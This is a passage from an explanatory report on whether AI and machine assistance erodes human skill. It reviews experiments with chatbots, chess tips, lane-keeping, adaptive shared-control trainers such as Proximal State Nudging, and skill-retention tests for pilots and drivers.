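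People don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results are also evidence of something other than atrophy. After getting instant answers, people may find it more tiresome to work them out themselves. Some may just have been annoyed at suddenly losing the chatbot, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had used it for hints. Most people were therefore willing to say how they had relied on the chatbot, but they may not have expected to do worse afterwards, and the published results include no measure of whether they noticed the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't learn what they are capable of. This is plausible, but these experiments did not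 test it.

### A game with no measurable harm

Other kinds of advice may do less damage, or none. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they clicked to steer a red square into moving targets. In some rounds, an AI drew a line to a suggested next position. People who always had these suggestions scored about 10 percentage points higher than people who never did.

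One group had AI suggestions for the first eight minutes and none for the next eight. Their scores dropped when the suggestions stopped, but only to about the level of people who had played alone throughout. The help had not measurably improved or harmed their ability to play alone. Karny and colleagues suggest that the game depends on quick visual decisions, which leave little for a player to hand over to the AI. Players also still had to click for themselves, and they often missed the suggested target or ignored the suggestion.

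This is a useful counterexample to the idea that any help weakens people, although with about 48 players in each group it can't rule out a small effect. It can't rule out atrophy of any size, because the players were beginners who played for 16 minutes. Karny and colleagues think the result may be relevant to assisted driving, but it would be a weak guide to lane-keeping because their AI never moved the square itself. An icon showed players whether the assistant was on, but the surveys did not measure how well they thought they could play without it.

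### Overrating oneself

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring self-knowledge. The study analysed 132 people solving puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI available, then alone again for about 8. In one group the AI could reveal the positions of three objects, and in another only one. Each request reduced the reward for solving that puzzle, so people had a reason to limit their requests.

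People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles did worse afterwards than people of similar initial ability who had not used AI. They placed 4.2 objects correctly on average, compared with 5.0, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. They had chosen to ask for help, so they may have differed in ways that matching on early performance didn't capture. People who asked for help on fewer puzzles did about as well as their matches.

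In the group with the more informative AI, people who started out weaker agreed more strongly that they had "found a strategy" than people who started out stronger (average ratings of 4.37 and 4.04). Without AI, the two ratings were almost the same (4.13 and 4.06). Yet people with AI who started out weaker were much slower and less accurate at the end than those who started out stronger. Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI had inflated the weaker group's confidence.

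Working with the AI may have made the loss harder for weaker participants to notice, but the evidence is thin. They rated themselves only 0.24 higher on having a strategy with AI than without it, and there were only about 20 of them in each group. Having a strategy also isn't quite the same as being good at the puzzles, since someone could have found a strategy that works well with three positions filled in and badly without them.

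Fernandes and colleagues (2026) also found that people overestimated how well they had done on logic problems with AI. They were judging their assisted performance, so this doesn't establish that they overrated their own skill. But it suggests that seeing the AI's answers is not enough for people to judge even the joint result accurately.

### Knowing and carrying on

The chess players in a 12-week experiment by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) seem to have understood their situation much better. The researchers recruited 216 chess club members with at least a year of training. Everyone practised on a platform that gave automatic tips at important moments. Half could also click a button for more help, including the best next move.

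Players with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They also played 24% fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from less practice. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, points out that both groups learned more than club members who had not used the platform. The button therefore slowed players' progress but didn't make them worse than when they started.

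These players knew that too much help was bad for them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. They still clicked for tips about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. When the researchers asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% chose to have no tips. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation.

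More skilled players were no better at resisting the button. More motivated players lost less progress, but the button still slowed them down. The players may have known that they were harming their progress without knowing by how much. A player might reasonably keep clicking if they thought the button made them lose a few more games a year, but might stop if they knew it was halving their progress.

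It probably helped that players chose to click a button for each request. A player who clicks it 11 times in a game can hardly fail to notice. A driver with lane-keeping chooses once, when they turn the system on, and the motor then corrects the steering automatically. Many drivers made even that choice years ago, because the system comes on whenever they start the car.

### Comparing the three arrangements

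None of these studies compared how well people notice a loss of skill under shared control, traded control and advice. The case that the loss is hardest to notice under shared control rests partly on the fact that people can't tell from the car's path who did what. It also rests on the games in which people felt more in control when a computer quietly cancelled their mistakes. The chess players add some support, because they could count the help they got and knew they were overusing it.

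To judge their own skill, people need to know what the machine did and how well they would have done without it. Advice usually makes clear what the machine did but leaves people to guess how they would have done alone, as with the doctor looking at a marker on the screen. Traded control also makes clear what the machine did, and people get evidence of how well they do alone whenever they take a turn. Shared control provides the least information about either when the motor's pushes are gentle, because the driver may not notice them and never gets a turn alone.

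The difference may be smaller than it sounds. A motor that tugs firmly at the wheel is easier to notice than some kinds of advice. A programmer whose coding assistant finishes each line technically accepts or rejects every suggestion, but an hour later they may not remember which half of a line was theirs. Which of the three categories the help belongs to probably matters less than how noticeable it is.

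A driver who could feel or see every correction would be more likely to realise how much the motor was doing. They could still be wrong about how well they would steer without it, just as the accountants could know what their software did without knowing what they had forgotten. And if they are like the chess players, they might realise they were getting worse and still leave the system on.

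## Can assistance be designed so that skill survives?

Assistance can probably be designed so that skill survives, at least for people who are still learning. In several experiments, people who practised with carefully limited help did about as well afterwards as people who practised alone, and sometimes better. Nobody has tested whether such help keeps experienced drivers or pilots from losing skill over the years.

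The chess players kept asking for tips they knew were bad for them, so designers can't count on people to limit their own use of help. Researchers have therefore built machines that limit their help automatically. Some help less as time passes or as the person improves. Others allow small mistakes, or give up control where the person seems likely to learn most.

### Help that fades

Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer (2010), in *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, tested fading help on 22 children without disabilities, who learned to drive a powered wheelchair along a black line on the floor. For half of them, motors in the joystick pushed the child's hand towards the right movement. A computer kept reducing the strength of the push:

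next strength = 0.9976 × current strength

The computer applied this rule at a rate that halved the push about every three minutes. About a fifth of the push was left when the researchers switched it off after seven and a half minutes. Both groups drove without help at the start and the end. The guided children reduced their steering errors more than the others, who did not improve significantly in ten minutes of driving alone.

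This result is better than that of Li and colleagues, whose controller never eased off and left learners worse at hitting targets. The difference may come from fading the guidance, but it may also come from the task. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues suggest that a push is good at teaching people when to begin a turn. The joystick also vibrated when a guided child cut a corner, a warning the other children did not get. The final test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

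A fixed schedule doesn't account for people learning at different speeds. The guided children's errors rose again partway through training, and the researchers suspect that the help faded too early for the slower learners.

In *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario*, Byeon, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead adjusted the help to how the person was flying. Forty novices steered a simulated multi-rotor aircraft between two buildings. A computer predicted each novice's path about two seconds ahead and compared it with recordings of experts. It allowed more deviation in open air, where the experts' own paths varied more. If the novice seemed likely to stay within the experts' range, they had full control. Otherwise, the assistance level, α, rose to 0.5 or 0.9.

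Fifteen people trained this way. Another 15 trained with a cruder system that either gave no help or took over completely, and ten practised without help. When everyone flew by hand afterwards, the group trained with adaptive help had improved most over their first flights. But the differences in improvement between the three groups were not statistically significant, and the estimated learning rates were mostly similar. The experiment is decent evidence that adaptive help did no harm over one session, but only weak evidence that it worked better than unassisted practice.

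In the cruder system, the hand controller vibrated whenever the computer took over. Some people treated the vibration as a punishment and began looking for inputs that would stop it, so they were partly learning to avoid the assistance instead of learning to fly.

Results from experiments like these are hard to generalise. According to the review *Haptic training*, research on robots that guide people's movements has been inconclusive because the tasks, machines and learners' skill differ so much between studies.

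### Easier parking that also teaches

Gradually withdrawing help suits a training course, but someone who buys a car with parking assistance wants parking to stay easy. Srivastava and colleagues cite Wada (2019) as one of the few attempts to combine assistance with maintaining skill. Wada asked whether a car could reduce the driver's workload and build skill at the same time. He proposed that the car help with what the driver can't do and leave them the parts they are weak at but can manage with reasonable effort. To guard against slacking, the help could also be too weak to park the car unless the driver keeps steering.

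Wada describes an experiment in which 18 people who drove less than once a month practised reversing into a parking space in a simulator. A motor turned the steering wheel towards the ideal path at full strength for six of them and at half strength for another six, while the last six had no help. When the motor was off again, the full-strength group kept closer to the ideal path than before practising, whether they started from the practised position or chose their own. The half-strength group improved significantly only from the practised position, and the unassisted group did not improve significantly from either.

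In this study, people learned most from the strongest help, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. With six people in each group, the result could easily be a fluke. The researchers had also told drivers to follow the motor and not resist it. A motor can demonstrate how to reverse into the same space from the same spot because the movement is nearly the same every time, but keeping a car in its lane in gusty wind has no single correct movement to copy.

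Wada ruled out pushing drivers further off course so that they learn to correct. This method has worked for some learners, including the novices on the surgical robot, but a patient or trainee can fail safely in a clinic or simulator, while a driver would be failing in traffic.

### Stepping in only when a mistake is costly

Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, proposed help that ignores minor mistakes. Their method, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, uses an action's Q-value, which is the total reward someone can expect after taking that action if every later action is the best available. The loss from a mistake is the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of the action the person chose. Once that loss passes a threshold, the machine may replace the person's action with its own, and the probability that it does so rises with the loss.

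Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 5. A slight drift in a wide, empty lane scores 1, so the driver has to spot and correct it. The same drift beside a parked lorry scores 30, and the car will probably steer. The driver still practises everyday corrections, which is close to what de Winter and Dodou recommended for steering assistance. Fitzsimons and colleagues' pendulum robot also left people plenty to do, and those who trained with it improved more than people who practised alone.

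Bragg and Brunskill's method has two drawbacks for real driving. The designer needs a good Q-value for every action in every situation, which a computer can learn in a simple game but which is much harder to get for a busy street. And because the override is partly random, the machine sometimes lets a serious mistake through. The learner may benefit from seeing what happens, but few people would accept this in a car.

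### Finding out what someone is ready to learn

The designs so far respond to how skilled people are or how serious their mistakes are. Srivastava and colleagues instead tried to estimate what people are ready to learn. They drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. On this view, practice is wasted on things people can already do and on things they can't do even with help.

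Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues first used the idea in Z-COACH, a coaching system for simulated racing (*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, 2025). Novices drove two laps alone and two with strong help, and the system compared the laps to find which improved most with help: steering, braking or throttle use. During five minutes of practice, the driver then handled that control alone while the car supplied 80% of the input for the other two.

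To check the diagnosis, the researchers showed videos of 20 drivers to a professional racing coach, who ranked the skills each driver should work on. For the ten drivers who had strong help, the system's rankings matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. Rankings based only on unassisted driving matched much less often. Of the three skills, the coach put braking first for only two of the 20 drivers, so there was less variety to predict.

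Thirty more people then practised either with this coaching or alone. Between the first laps and the last, the coached drivers' lap times fell by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 for the others. The coached drivers also drove more smoothly and crossed the lane lines less often. One said they "didn't feel like I was better when doing it", but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. How well assisted practice seems to be going may be a poor guide to what someone is learning.

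### How Proximal State Nudging works

Proximal State Nudging (Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same comparison to situations, or states, instead of skills. A state might be entering a certain bend at a certain speed and position on the track.

The method first estimates how learnable each situation is. It takes the reward people can expect from then on with assistance, subtracts the reward they can expect without it, and rescales the difference to run from 0 to 1. In the invented figures below, a gap of 40 points counts as a learnability of 1.

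| Situation | Reward with help | Reward alone | Gap | Learnability | Assistance level (starting from 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 92 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.74 |
| Tight bend at moderate speed | 85 | 55 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Same bend, much too fast | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.70 |

The straight is too easy to teach this driver much. The bend is too hard at high speed, because the driver does badly even with help. At moderate speed, help makes a big difference, and under this method that counts as a sign that the driver is close to managing alone.

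Next, the machine plans a short way ahead. It compares several possible paths and gives each a score:

score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × task reward

The machine takes the first step of the path with the highest score and then plans again. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and rewards also run from 0 to 1. A cautious path with a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.55. A path that takes the bend slightly wide, with 0.7 for both, scores 0.70. A path onto the grass, with a learnability of 0.5 but a reward of only 0.1, scores 0.30. The machine therefore nudges the driver slightly wide.

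Finally, the machine reduces its help where there is most to learn:

α′ = α × (1 − learnability)

For the tight bend, α′ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. If the bend needs 10 degrees of steering and the driver turns only 4, the car steers 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 degrees. At the original α of 0.8, it would have steered 8.8 degrees, and the driver would hardly have noticed anything wrong. This step is based on the idea that people can link a result to their own actions only when they are getting little help.

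Srivastava and colleagues say they normally rescale the gap with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A plain sigmoid turns a gap of zero into 0.5, so the machine would halve its help even where there was nothing to learn. A designer would have to shift the curve to get the behaviour in the table. For their first test, the researchers used a simpler linear rescaling.

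The method also treats a gap in reward as a sign that someone can learn, which won't always be true. A person with a permanently weak arm may do far better with help in every situation and never manage alone. A large gap also means the person does much worse without help, so the machine gives up control where they are most likely to go wrong. Their only protection there is the task reward in the planning step and whatever help remains.

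### Simulated moon landings

The first test used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. The learners were computer programs that improved by trial and error over 300 attempts. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with ordinary blending, Bragg and Brunskill's method, an assistant trained to raise the score while staying close to the player's input, and no help.

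After training, the programs that had learned with Proximal State Nudging landed best once the help was removed. They did better than programs that had trained without help, and they crashed far less often while learning. While the help was on, they scored about as well as programs using Bragg and Brunskill's method.

The researchers set α at just 0.1, because more help did not improve the assisted landings and made the unassisted ones worse. This suggests that blending can easily interfere with learning. But the learner was a program, which doesn't get bored, slack off or go months between attempts, so the test mainly shows that the method can work under favourable conditions.

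### Racing and parking with people

Srivastava and colleagues then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of a two-mile racetrack and 30 tried to parallel park in a 13-metre gap between two cars. For each task, ten people practised with blending at an α of 0.8, ten with the new method and ten alone. Everyone drove twice without help before practising and again afterwards.

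In the racing experiment, students with blending had fewer collisions than those who practised alone, but their lap times improved less. The new method was meant to provide both benefits, and it partly did.

| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2 laps | 4 attempts |
| Gains under the new method, compared with blending | About 5 times as large for lap time; also larger for smoothness and similarity to an expert's path, but not significantly | Larger, but the clear differences were mostly from an unfamiliar starting angle (over 7 times as large) |
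| Gains under the new method, compared with practising alone | Larger for smoothness and similarity to an expert's path, smaller for lap time | Larger, again mostly from an unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice, compared with practising alone | Less than half as many | Less than 60% as many |
| Collisions during practice, compared with blending | Both low | More |

Two of these results went against the new method. On the racetrack, people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control, which would fit the other two measures. But the researchers had told everyone to finish the lap as quickly as possible, so lap time best matches what people were trying to do. Z-COACH's drivers had improved their lap times more than those who practised alone, so the two racing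 studies disagree on lap time.

In parking, plain blending was significantly safer during practice, possibly because the planning step did not favour safer starting positions. The researchers gave every candidate position the same task reward, so the machine chose between them by learnability alone.

The "seven times" figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is relative to the improvement of the blending group, who had hardly any practice at steering for themselves. The less that group improved, the larger the ratio.

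That points to a bigger problem with the comparison. The new method leads people into different situations than blending does, but it also gives them more control. A group that practised with ordinary blending at an α of 0.3 or 0.4 might have learned just as much. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from finding learnable situations and how much from helping less. If it was mostly the second, carmakers could get the same result with a much simpler system.

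### Would it help someone with a skill to lose?

The paper's title refers to reducing skill atrophy, but the experiments measured what novices gained in about an hour. None of the participants had a skill built over years, and none were retested a month later. Srivastava and colleagues themselves call for longer studies of retention.

For experienced drivers, the formula could even have the opposite of its intended effect. A driver with thirty years' experience may steer as well alone as with help. The gap is then zero in every situation, so learnability is zero and α′ stays at 0.8. The car does most of the steering, which could erode the considerable skill the driver already has.

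If this driver then got worse, a gap would open, so the car would help less and the driver would get some practice back. Skill would slip a little before the system corrected it, just as a room cools slightly before a thermostat turns on the heating. That might be good enough, since people can relearn a rusty skill quickly. But it works only if the car keeps measuring how well the driver does without help. In Lunar Lander, the computer updated its estimates every 30 attempts. For the human experiments, the researchers calculated the estimates in advance from other novices and left them unchanged. A car with fixed estimates would keep giving the same help in the same situations, however much its driver declined.

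Bragg and Brunskill's approach looks better suited to keeping a skill that someone already has. An expert rarely makes a serious mistake, so the machine would hardly ever step in and the expert would do nearly all the steering. The drawback is that a driver who bought lane-keeping to make motorway trips less tiring would again have to correct every small drift.

Proximal State Nudging also needs an expert controller to blend with. For racing, the researchers built one from human experts' laps, and for parking they used a controller that plans the manoeuvre mathematically. This limits what the method can teach. If the controller steers badly in snow, drivers do poorly there both with and without help, so the gap between the two is small and the method rates snow as unlearnable. It would then tend to direct practice away from the conditions in which the driver will have to manage alone.

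### An untested assumption about credit

Srivastava and colleagues designed the method partly to deal with misattribution, but they did not measure misattribution in either experiment or ask the drivers which corrections were their own.

The blending group's small gains don't settle the question, because they can be explained without misattribution. With α at 0.8, people supplied only a fifth of each command, and they would have learned little from that even if they had known exactly what the machine was doing. Participants' comments don't settle it either, because they were about what people had learned, not about who was steering. Several people who practised parking with the new method said they had learned where to turn the wheel, while people who practised alone mostly mentioned getting used to how sensitive the wheel was.

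The researchers could have asked drivers after each practice lap what share of the steering had been their own, then checked the answers against the log. If, among drivers who received the same amount of help, those who most overestimated their share also learned least, that would support the idea that misattribution interferes with learning.

### Safety now or skill later

Every design here gives up some immediate safety or comfort for the sake of later skill. Proximal State Nudging expresses this trade-off explicitly as two weights. Srivastava and colleagues set both to 0.5, a reasonable starting point in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one. On a road, the right balance depends on how often the driver will have to manage without help.

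As a made-up example, suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year, and the risk of a crash per 1,000 miles is 1 unit with help, 2 without help if the driver is in practice, and 4 without help if the driver is rusty. Suppose also that the driver can stay in practice by steering an extra 400 miles by hand.

| Miles a year when help is unavailable | Yearly risk without practice | Yearly risk with 400 miles of practice |
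|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

Practice prevents more risk than it causes when the help is unavailable for 500 miles, but causes more than it prevents when the help is unavailable for only 100. In the second case, it is safer to let the driver get rusty. This complicates Bainbridge's argument that better automation needs more training. If practising on the real task is dangerous, the operator of a very reliable machine may be better off not practising, at least not on the real task.

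A driver's mistakes during practice do almost no harm in a simulator, and they do less harm on a quiet, dry road with automatic emergency braking still on than in traffic. An assistance system could reduce its help only in places like these and give full help everywhere else. But the driver would then get no practice at difficult moments, such as a gust on a wet bridge, when a loss of skill matters most.

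It also matters who bears the risk. A racing student who spins off a simulated track harms nobody, and a hobby driver on a real track has chosen the danger. On a public road, some of the risk falls on passengers, cyclists and people in other cars, who have not agreed to take part in anyone's training. Societies accept this risk from learner drivers, but with conditions, such as an instructor in the next seat. Quietly reducing a driver's help on an ordinary commute is harder for a carmaker to justify, especially if the driver needs practice mainly because the carmaker's system took it away.

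Employers are in a better position to do this fairly. An airline can spend some of the money it saves through automation on simulator time, so that pilots can practise without putting passengers at risk. Private motorists have no employer to pay for their practice. Carmakers could offer an optional practice mode, though the chess players' behaviour suggests that many drivers would leave it off.

Whoever decides, drivers need to know when the car is helping less. Someone who is used to an α of 0.8 and enters a bend where it has dropped to 0.2 gets a quarter of the usual help, but may still turn the wheel as little as usual. Byeon and colleagues gave their adaptive group a different vibration for each level of help, and everyone in that group said they could tell them apart. With a similar signal in the steering wheel, drivers would know before the bend that they were about to get less help,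 and afterwards how much of the steering had been their own.

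## How can a hidden loss be found and repaired?

The surest way to find a hidden loss is to switch the assistance off and test the person, preferably in a simulator. Practising without assistance should repair any loss the test finds, often quickly. Airlines do some of this testing and practice, though a pilot can pass the usual checks even when their skills have noticeably declined. Hardly anyone tests drivers again once they have a licence.

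### Four ways to look for a loss

Unassisted tests cost time and money, so an employer might start with cheaper evidence.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted test in a simulator | What someone can do alone when they are alert and expecting a test | How they would cope with a surprise, and any skill the test leaves out |
| Separate logs of the person's and the machine's inputs | How much each contributes | Whether someone contributes less because they have lost skill or because they have eased off |
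| Rate and size of the machine's corrections | How often the machine steps in, and how far | Changes in roads, weather or software that also affect the corrections |
| Self-assessment | What people believe about their own skill | Losses they have had no chance to notice |

Counting corrections takes little effort, but the count is easy to misread. If a lane-keeping system corrected a driver 20 times per 100 kilometres last year and 30 times this year, the driver may have got worse or may have switched to a route with more bends. Comparing drives on the same stretch of road, in similar weather and with the same software, would rule out some explanations other than lost skill.

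Self-assessments are more useful when they are specific. An instructor can't easily test a pilot's claim that their hand flying is fine. But if the pilot predicts that they will stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed on a missed approach, a simulator test can show whether they were right. The pilot then learns something about how well they judge their own skill, as well as how well they fly.

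Logs are probably most useful for choosing whom to test. Suppose a bus company has 1,000 drivers, and 100 of them have lost a worrying amount of skill. An alarm based on the logs flags 70 of those 100, but also 180 of the other 900. By testing these 250 drivers, the company can find most of the weak ones with a quarter of the effort of testing everyone. It should not discipline anyone because of the alarm alone, since 72% of the flagged drivers have not lost a worrying amount of skill. It should also test some of the remaining drivers at random, because the alarm missed 30 weak ones.

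### Fitting a model to a person's control

A log can show more than how much someone contributes. Researchers at Delft University of Technology use recordings of stick movements to work out how a person turns what they see into a correction. Pool and Zaal (2016), in *A Cybernetic Approach to Assess the Training of Manual Control Skills*, applied the method to simulator training. In simplified form, their kind of model is:

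stick movement = gain × (error + lead time × rate at which the error is growing) + remnant

The gain is how strongly the person corrects the error, as with the driver in the crosswind example. The lead time is how much they allow for where the error is heading. The response delay is how long they take to respond to the error. The remnant is the stick movement that the rest of the formula can't explain, including random or inconsistent movements.

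Suppose a pilot has a gain of 3, a lead time of 1 second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. The plane's nose is 2 degrees too low and dropping 0.5 degrees a second. About 0.3 seconds later, the pilot moves the stick 3 × (2 + 1 × 0.5) = 7.5 degrees. A computer fits the model by searching for the gain, lead time and delay that best reproduce the pilot's recorded stick movements.

The researchers have people use a stick to follow a target that moves unpredictably. The target's motion is the sum of ten waves of known frequencies. Stick movement at those frequencies is mostly a response to the target, and movement at other frequencies is called remnant.

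In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) used the method to study what people lose without practice. Thirty-eight novices learned to control the pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tilt to either side) of a simulated airliner that was close to stalling. They trained for 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group then returned after six months, another after three and six months, and the last after two, four and six months.

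| Measure | During training | At the first test after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Fell to about 1.3° in pitch and 1.8° in roll | Rose by 0.19° in pitch and 0.58° in roll |
| Gain | Rose from about 2.2 to 3.1 in pitch and from 1.4 to 2.1 in roll | Higher still |
| Response delay | Fell by about 0.12 seconds | About the same, or shorter |
| Remnant | Fell | Rose |

The novices kept most of their skill. The extra error was roughly 5% of their training gains in pitch and 13% of those in roll. They had mastered pitch sooner, so they had practised it for longer after they stopped improving, which probably helped them retain it.

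Gain alone can mislead anyone trying to detect a loss of skill from logs. In the crosswind example, the driver's skill declined because they corrected less strongly, but these novices corrected more strongly after the break and still did worse. Gain had also risen while they were learning, so its rise after the break could be mistaken for improvement. Wijlens suggests that they corrected more strongly because they were concentrating hard after so long away. They may also have become less consistent, since the remnant grew, but the evidence is mixed. Remnant tends to grow whenever people move the stick more, and the model explained slightly more of their movements than at the end of training.

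### How quickly the skill went and came back

In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) found no significant difference between people returning for the first time after two, three or six months. They infer that skill drops quickly at first and then levels off. But each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a steady decline.

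The novices relearned faster than they had first learned. In the group that was away for the full six months, each original training run closed about 6% of the remaining gap between a person's pitch error and the level at which they stopped improving. At the six-month test, each run closed about 23%.

After two months away, five refresher runs (less than eight minutes of flying) brought people's errors back to about their previous level, but five runs were not enough after three months. Wijlens and colleagues cautiously take this as support for short, frequent refreshers. Their six-month results offer little evidence for that idea, because people with no practice in between did about as well as those who had come back at two and four months. The three-month group also did worst at six months, so it may have included more people who forget quickly.

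People differed a good deal. At the six-month test, eight of the 38 people stayed within the normal end-of-training range in both pitch and roll throughout. One person was still considerably worse after 25 more runs. A fixed refresher schedule would waste some people's time and give others too little practice, which is a good reason to test individuals.

The method is not yet ready for checking airline pilots or drivers. The model explained only about 65% of the novices' stick movement in pitch and 58% in roll, and it cannot measure cognitive skills. According to the review *Manual control cybernetics*, the field's current theory rests mainly on methods from the 1960s that capture only part of human control. Some researchers are trying to extend it. *Development and application of a hybrid control theory model* describes re-estimating gain and delay for any period the model fits poorly, and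 applying this to pilots in a realistic flight simulation.

The novices had also stopped practising entirely. To study drivers who still do part of the steering, researchers would have to fit the model with the motor off.

### Showing people what the machine did

A machine can notify people of its corrections before, during or after making them. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments in which people supervised an aircraft. Participants accepted the system more readily and performed better when they received messages about what it was about to do.

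That is a good reason to use such messages, but better performance with the system on doesn't measure unassisted skill. The messages could help people keep their cognitive skills if people first decided what they would do and then compared that with the system's plan. But the messages could also weaken those skills by making it unnecessary to think ahead.

Telling people in advance what the machine will do may not correct misattribution either. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of agency, describes an experiment that flashed hints before people pressed a key, too briefly for them to notice. Hints that matched the key they pressed did not make them faster, but did make them feel more in control. If advance messages have a similar effect, people might feel more responsible for the machine's actions. To find out whether a display works, researchers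 would need to ask people whether they or the machine made each correction, and check their answers against the log.

Information during or after a correction seems better suited to this. The driver can feel a firm push on the steering wheel during the correction, and a summary at the end of the trip could show, for example, that the motor did 60% of the steering in bends.

Even with a perfect summary, the driver would have to guess how well they would steer alone, so it would help to show a recent unassisted result beside it. Knowing about the corrections also doesn't replace practice, because a driver who reads every evening that the motor corrected the steering 400 times has not made any of those corrections themselves.

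### What aviation requires

Aviation rules require pilots to have flown recently. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that US regulators drew on the 1971 experiment in which people forgot procedures faster than hand-eye skills. When Casner and colleagues published their 747 study in 2014, US pilots could fly without passengers under visual flight rules after almost two years of not flying. For instrument flying, which demands more cognitive skill, the limit was six months.

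The rule for visual flying seems lenient for beginners, because the private pilots in Childs and colleagues' study lost much of their skill within eight months.

For airline pilots, the main weakness of such rules is that they count flying regardless of how much of it the pilot did. Casner's 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet only one of the 16 made no errors when navigating without the flight computer. US and European rules generally require an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Haslbeck and colleagues' long-haul captains averaged about that many every month, yet a quarter of them strayed outside the licence limits.

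Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks, which test some of their skills directly. These checks set a minimum standard, so a once excellent pilot can lose a good deal of skill and still pass. All the pilots in Ebbatson's study, including the notably weak ones, had just passed their checks. Airlines could learn more by comparing each pilot's scores with their earlier ones. They could also vary the failures that pilots rehearse, as Casner's results suggest.

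The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged more practice between checks. In 2013, it urged airlines in a safety alert (SAFO 13002) to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In 2022, it issued a broader advisory circular on managing the flight path (AC 120-123), which also covers monitoring and the use of automation. Both documents are guidance and do not require pilots to fly a set number of hours by hand.

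It is also unclear how much pilots practise as a result. Wijlens noted in 2019 that the FAA had not designed a method for determining how often pilots use their manual flying skills. Airlines could measure this themselves, because flight recorders store when the autopilot is on. They should count manual flying with the flight director separately from manual flying without it.

The evidence that this kind of practice works is reasonable but indirect. European airline pilots who had recently done more hand flying flew more precisely, but nobody had assigned them to do it. Wijlens's novices recovered with practice, but on a much simpler task. An airline could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its pilots an extra simulator session every three months, flown without the autopilot or flight director, and then comparing the two groups on manoeuvres that neither had rehearsed. The sessions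 would need to include navigation and fault-finding, because hand flying alone does not exercise those skills.

### What driving requires

Most drivers take a practical test only once. Some countries check older drivers' eyesight or health at licence renewal, but neither check would reveal that a driver's steering skill had declined.

Rules for assisted cars concentrate on attention. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision, and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if they are not. Euro NCAP's 2026 safety-rating protocols also give cars credit for detecting distracted or drowsy drivers. This is sensible, because a lapse of attention can immediately cause a crash. But a driver can watch the road attentively and still steer badly when the motor cuts out.

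Some rules require a car to show when it intervenes. UN Regulation 79 requires a warning light whenever a corrective steering function acts, for example to stop the car leaving its lane. That works for occasional interventions, but lane-centring steers almost all the time, so a similar light would be on for most of the trip and would soon mean nothing to the driver. A display of how hard the motor is steering would be more informative.

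Regular retests for every driver would be expensive and unpopular, and there is too little evidence of lasting skill loss to justify them yet. A voluntary check in the car would cost much less, because a car with lane-keeping already has a camera that measures its position in the lane. On a quiet, dry road, the car could offer to switch lane-keeping off for ten minutes while leaving emergency braking on. It could then measure how steadily the driver steers and compare the result with those from earlier years. The ten minutes would also give the driver practice. However, a loss might not show on an easy road, and the drivers who most need the check may be the least likely to accept it.

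### Which skills to keep

Some skills are not worth keeping, because practice takes time that people could spend on something else and can be dangerous on a real road or in a real aircraft. A sensible way to decide which skills to keep is to ask whether the machine can fail and, if it does, whether a person must act and how quickly.

| Skill | Can the machine fail? | Must a person then act? | How quickly? | Reasonable policy |
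|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car that has lane-keeping | Yes, for example in snow | Yes | Within seconds | Practise regularly |
| Navigating an airliner without its flight computer | Yes | Yes, though air traffic control can help | Within minutes | Practise occasionally and keep clear instructions to hand |
| Finding the way without satellite navigation | Yes | Yes, but the driver can stop and ask | No hurry | Let it fade |
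| Steering a car that can always stop itself safely | Yes | No | Not applicable | Let it fade |

The answers depend on where people are and who can help them. Wijlens gives the example of a 32-month mission to Mars, whose crew could get neither real-time help from Earth nor replacement members. They would need to keep skills that astronauts near Earth could safely leave to others.

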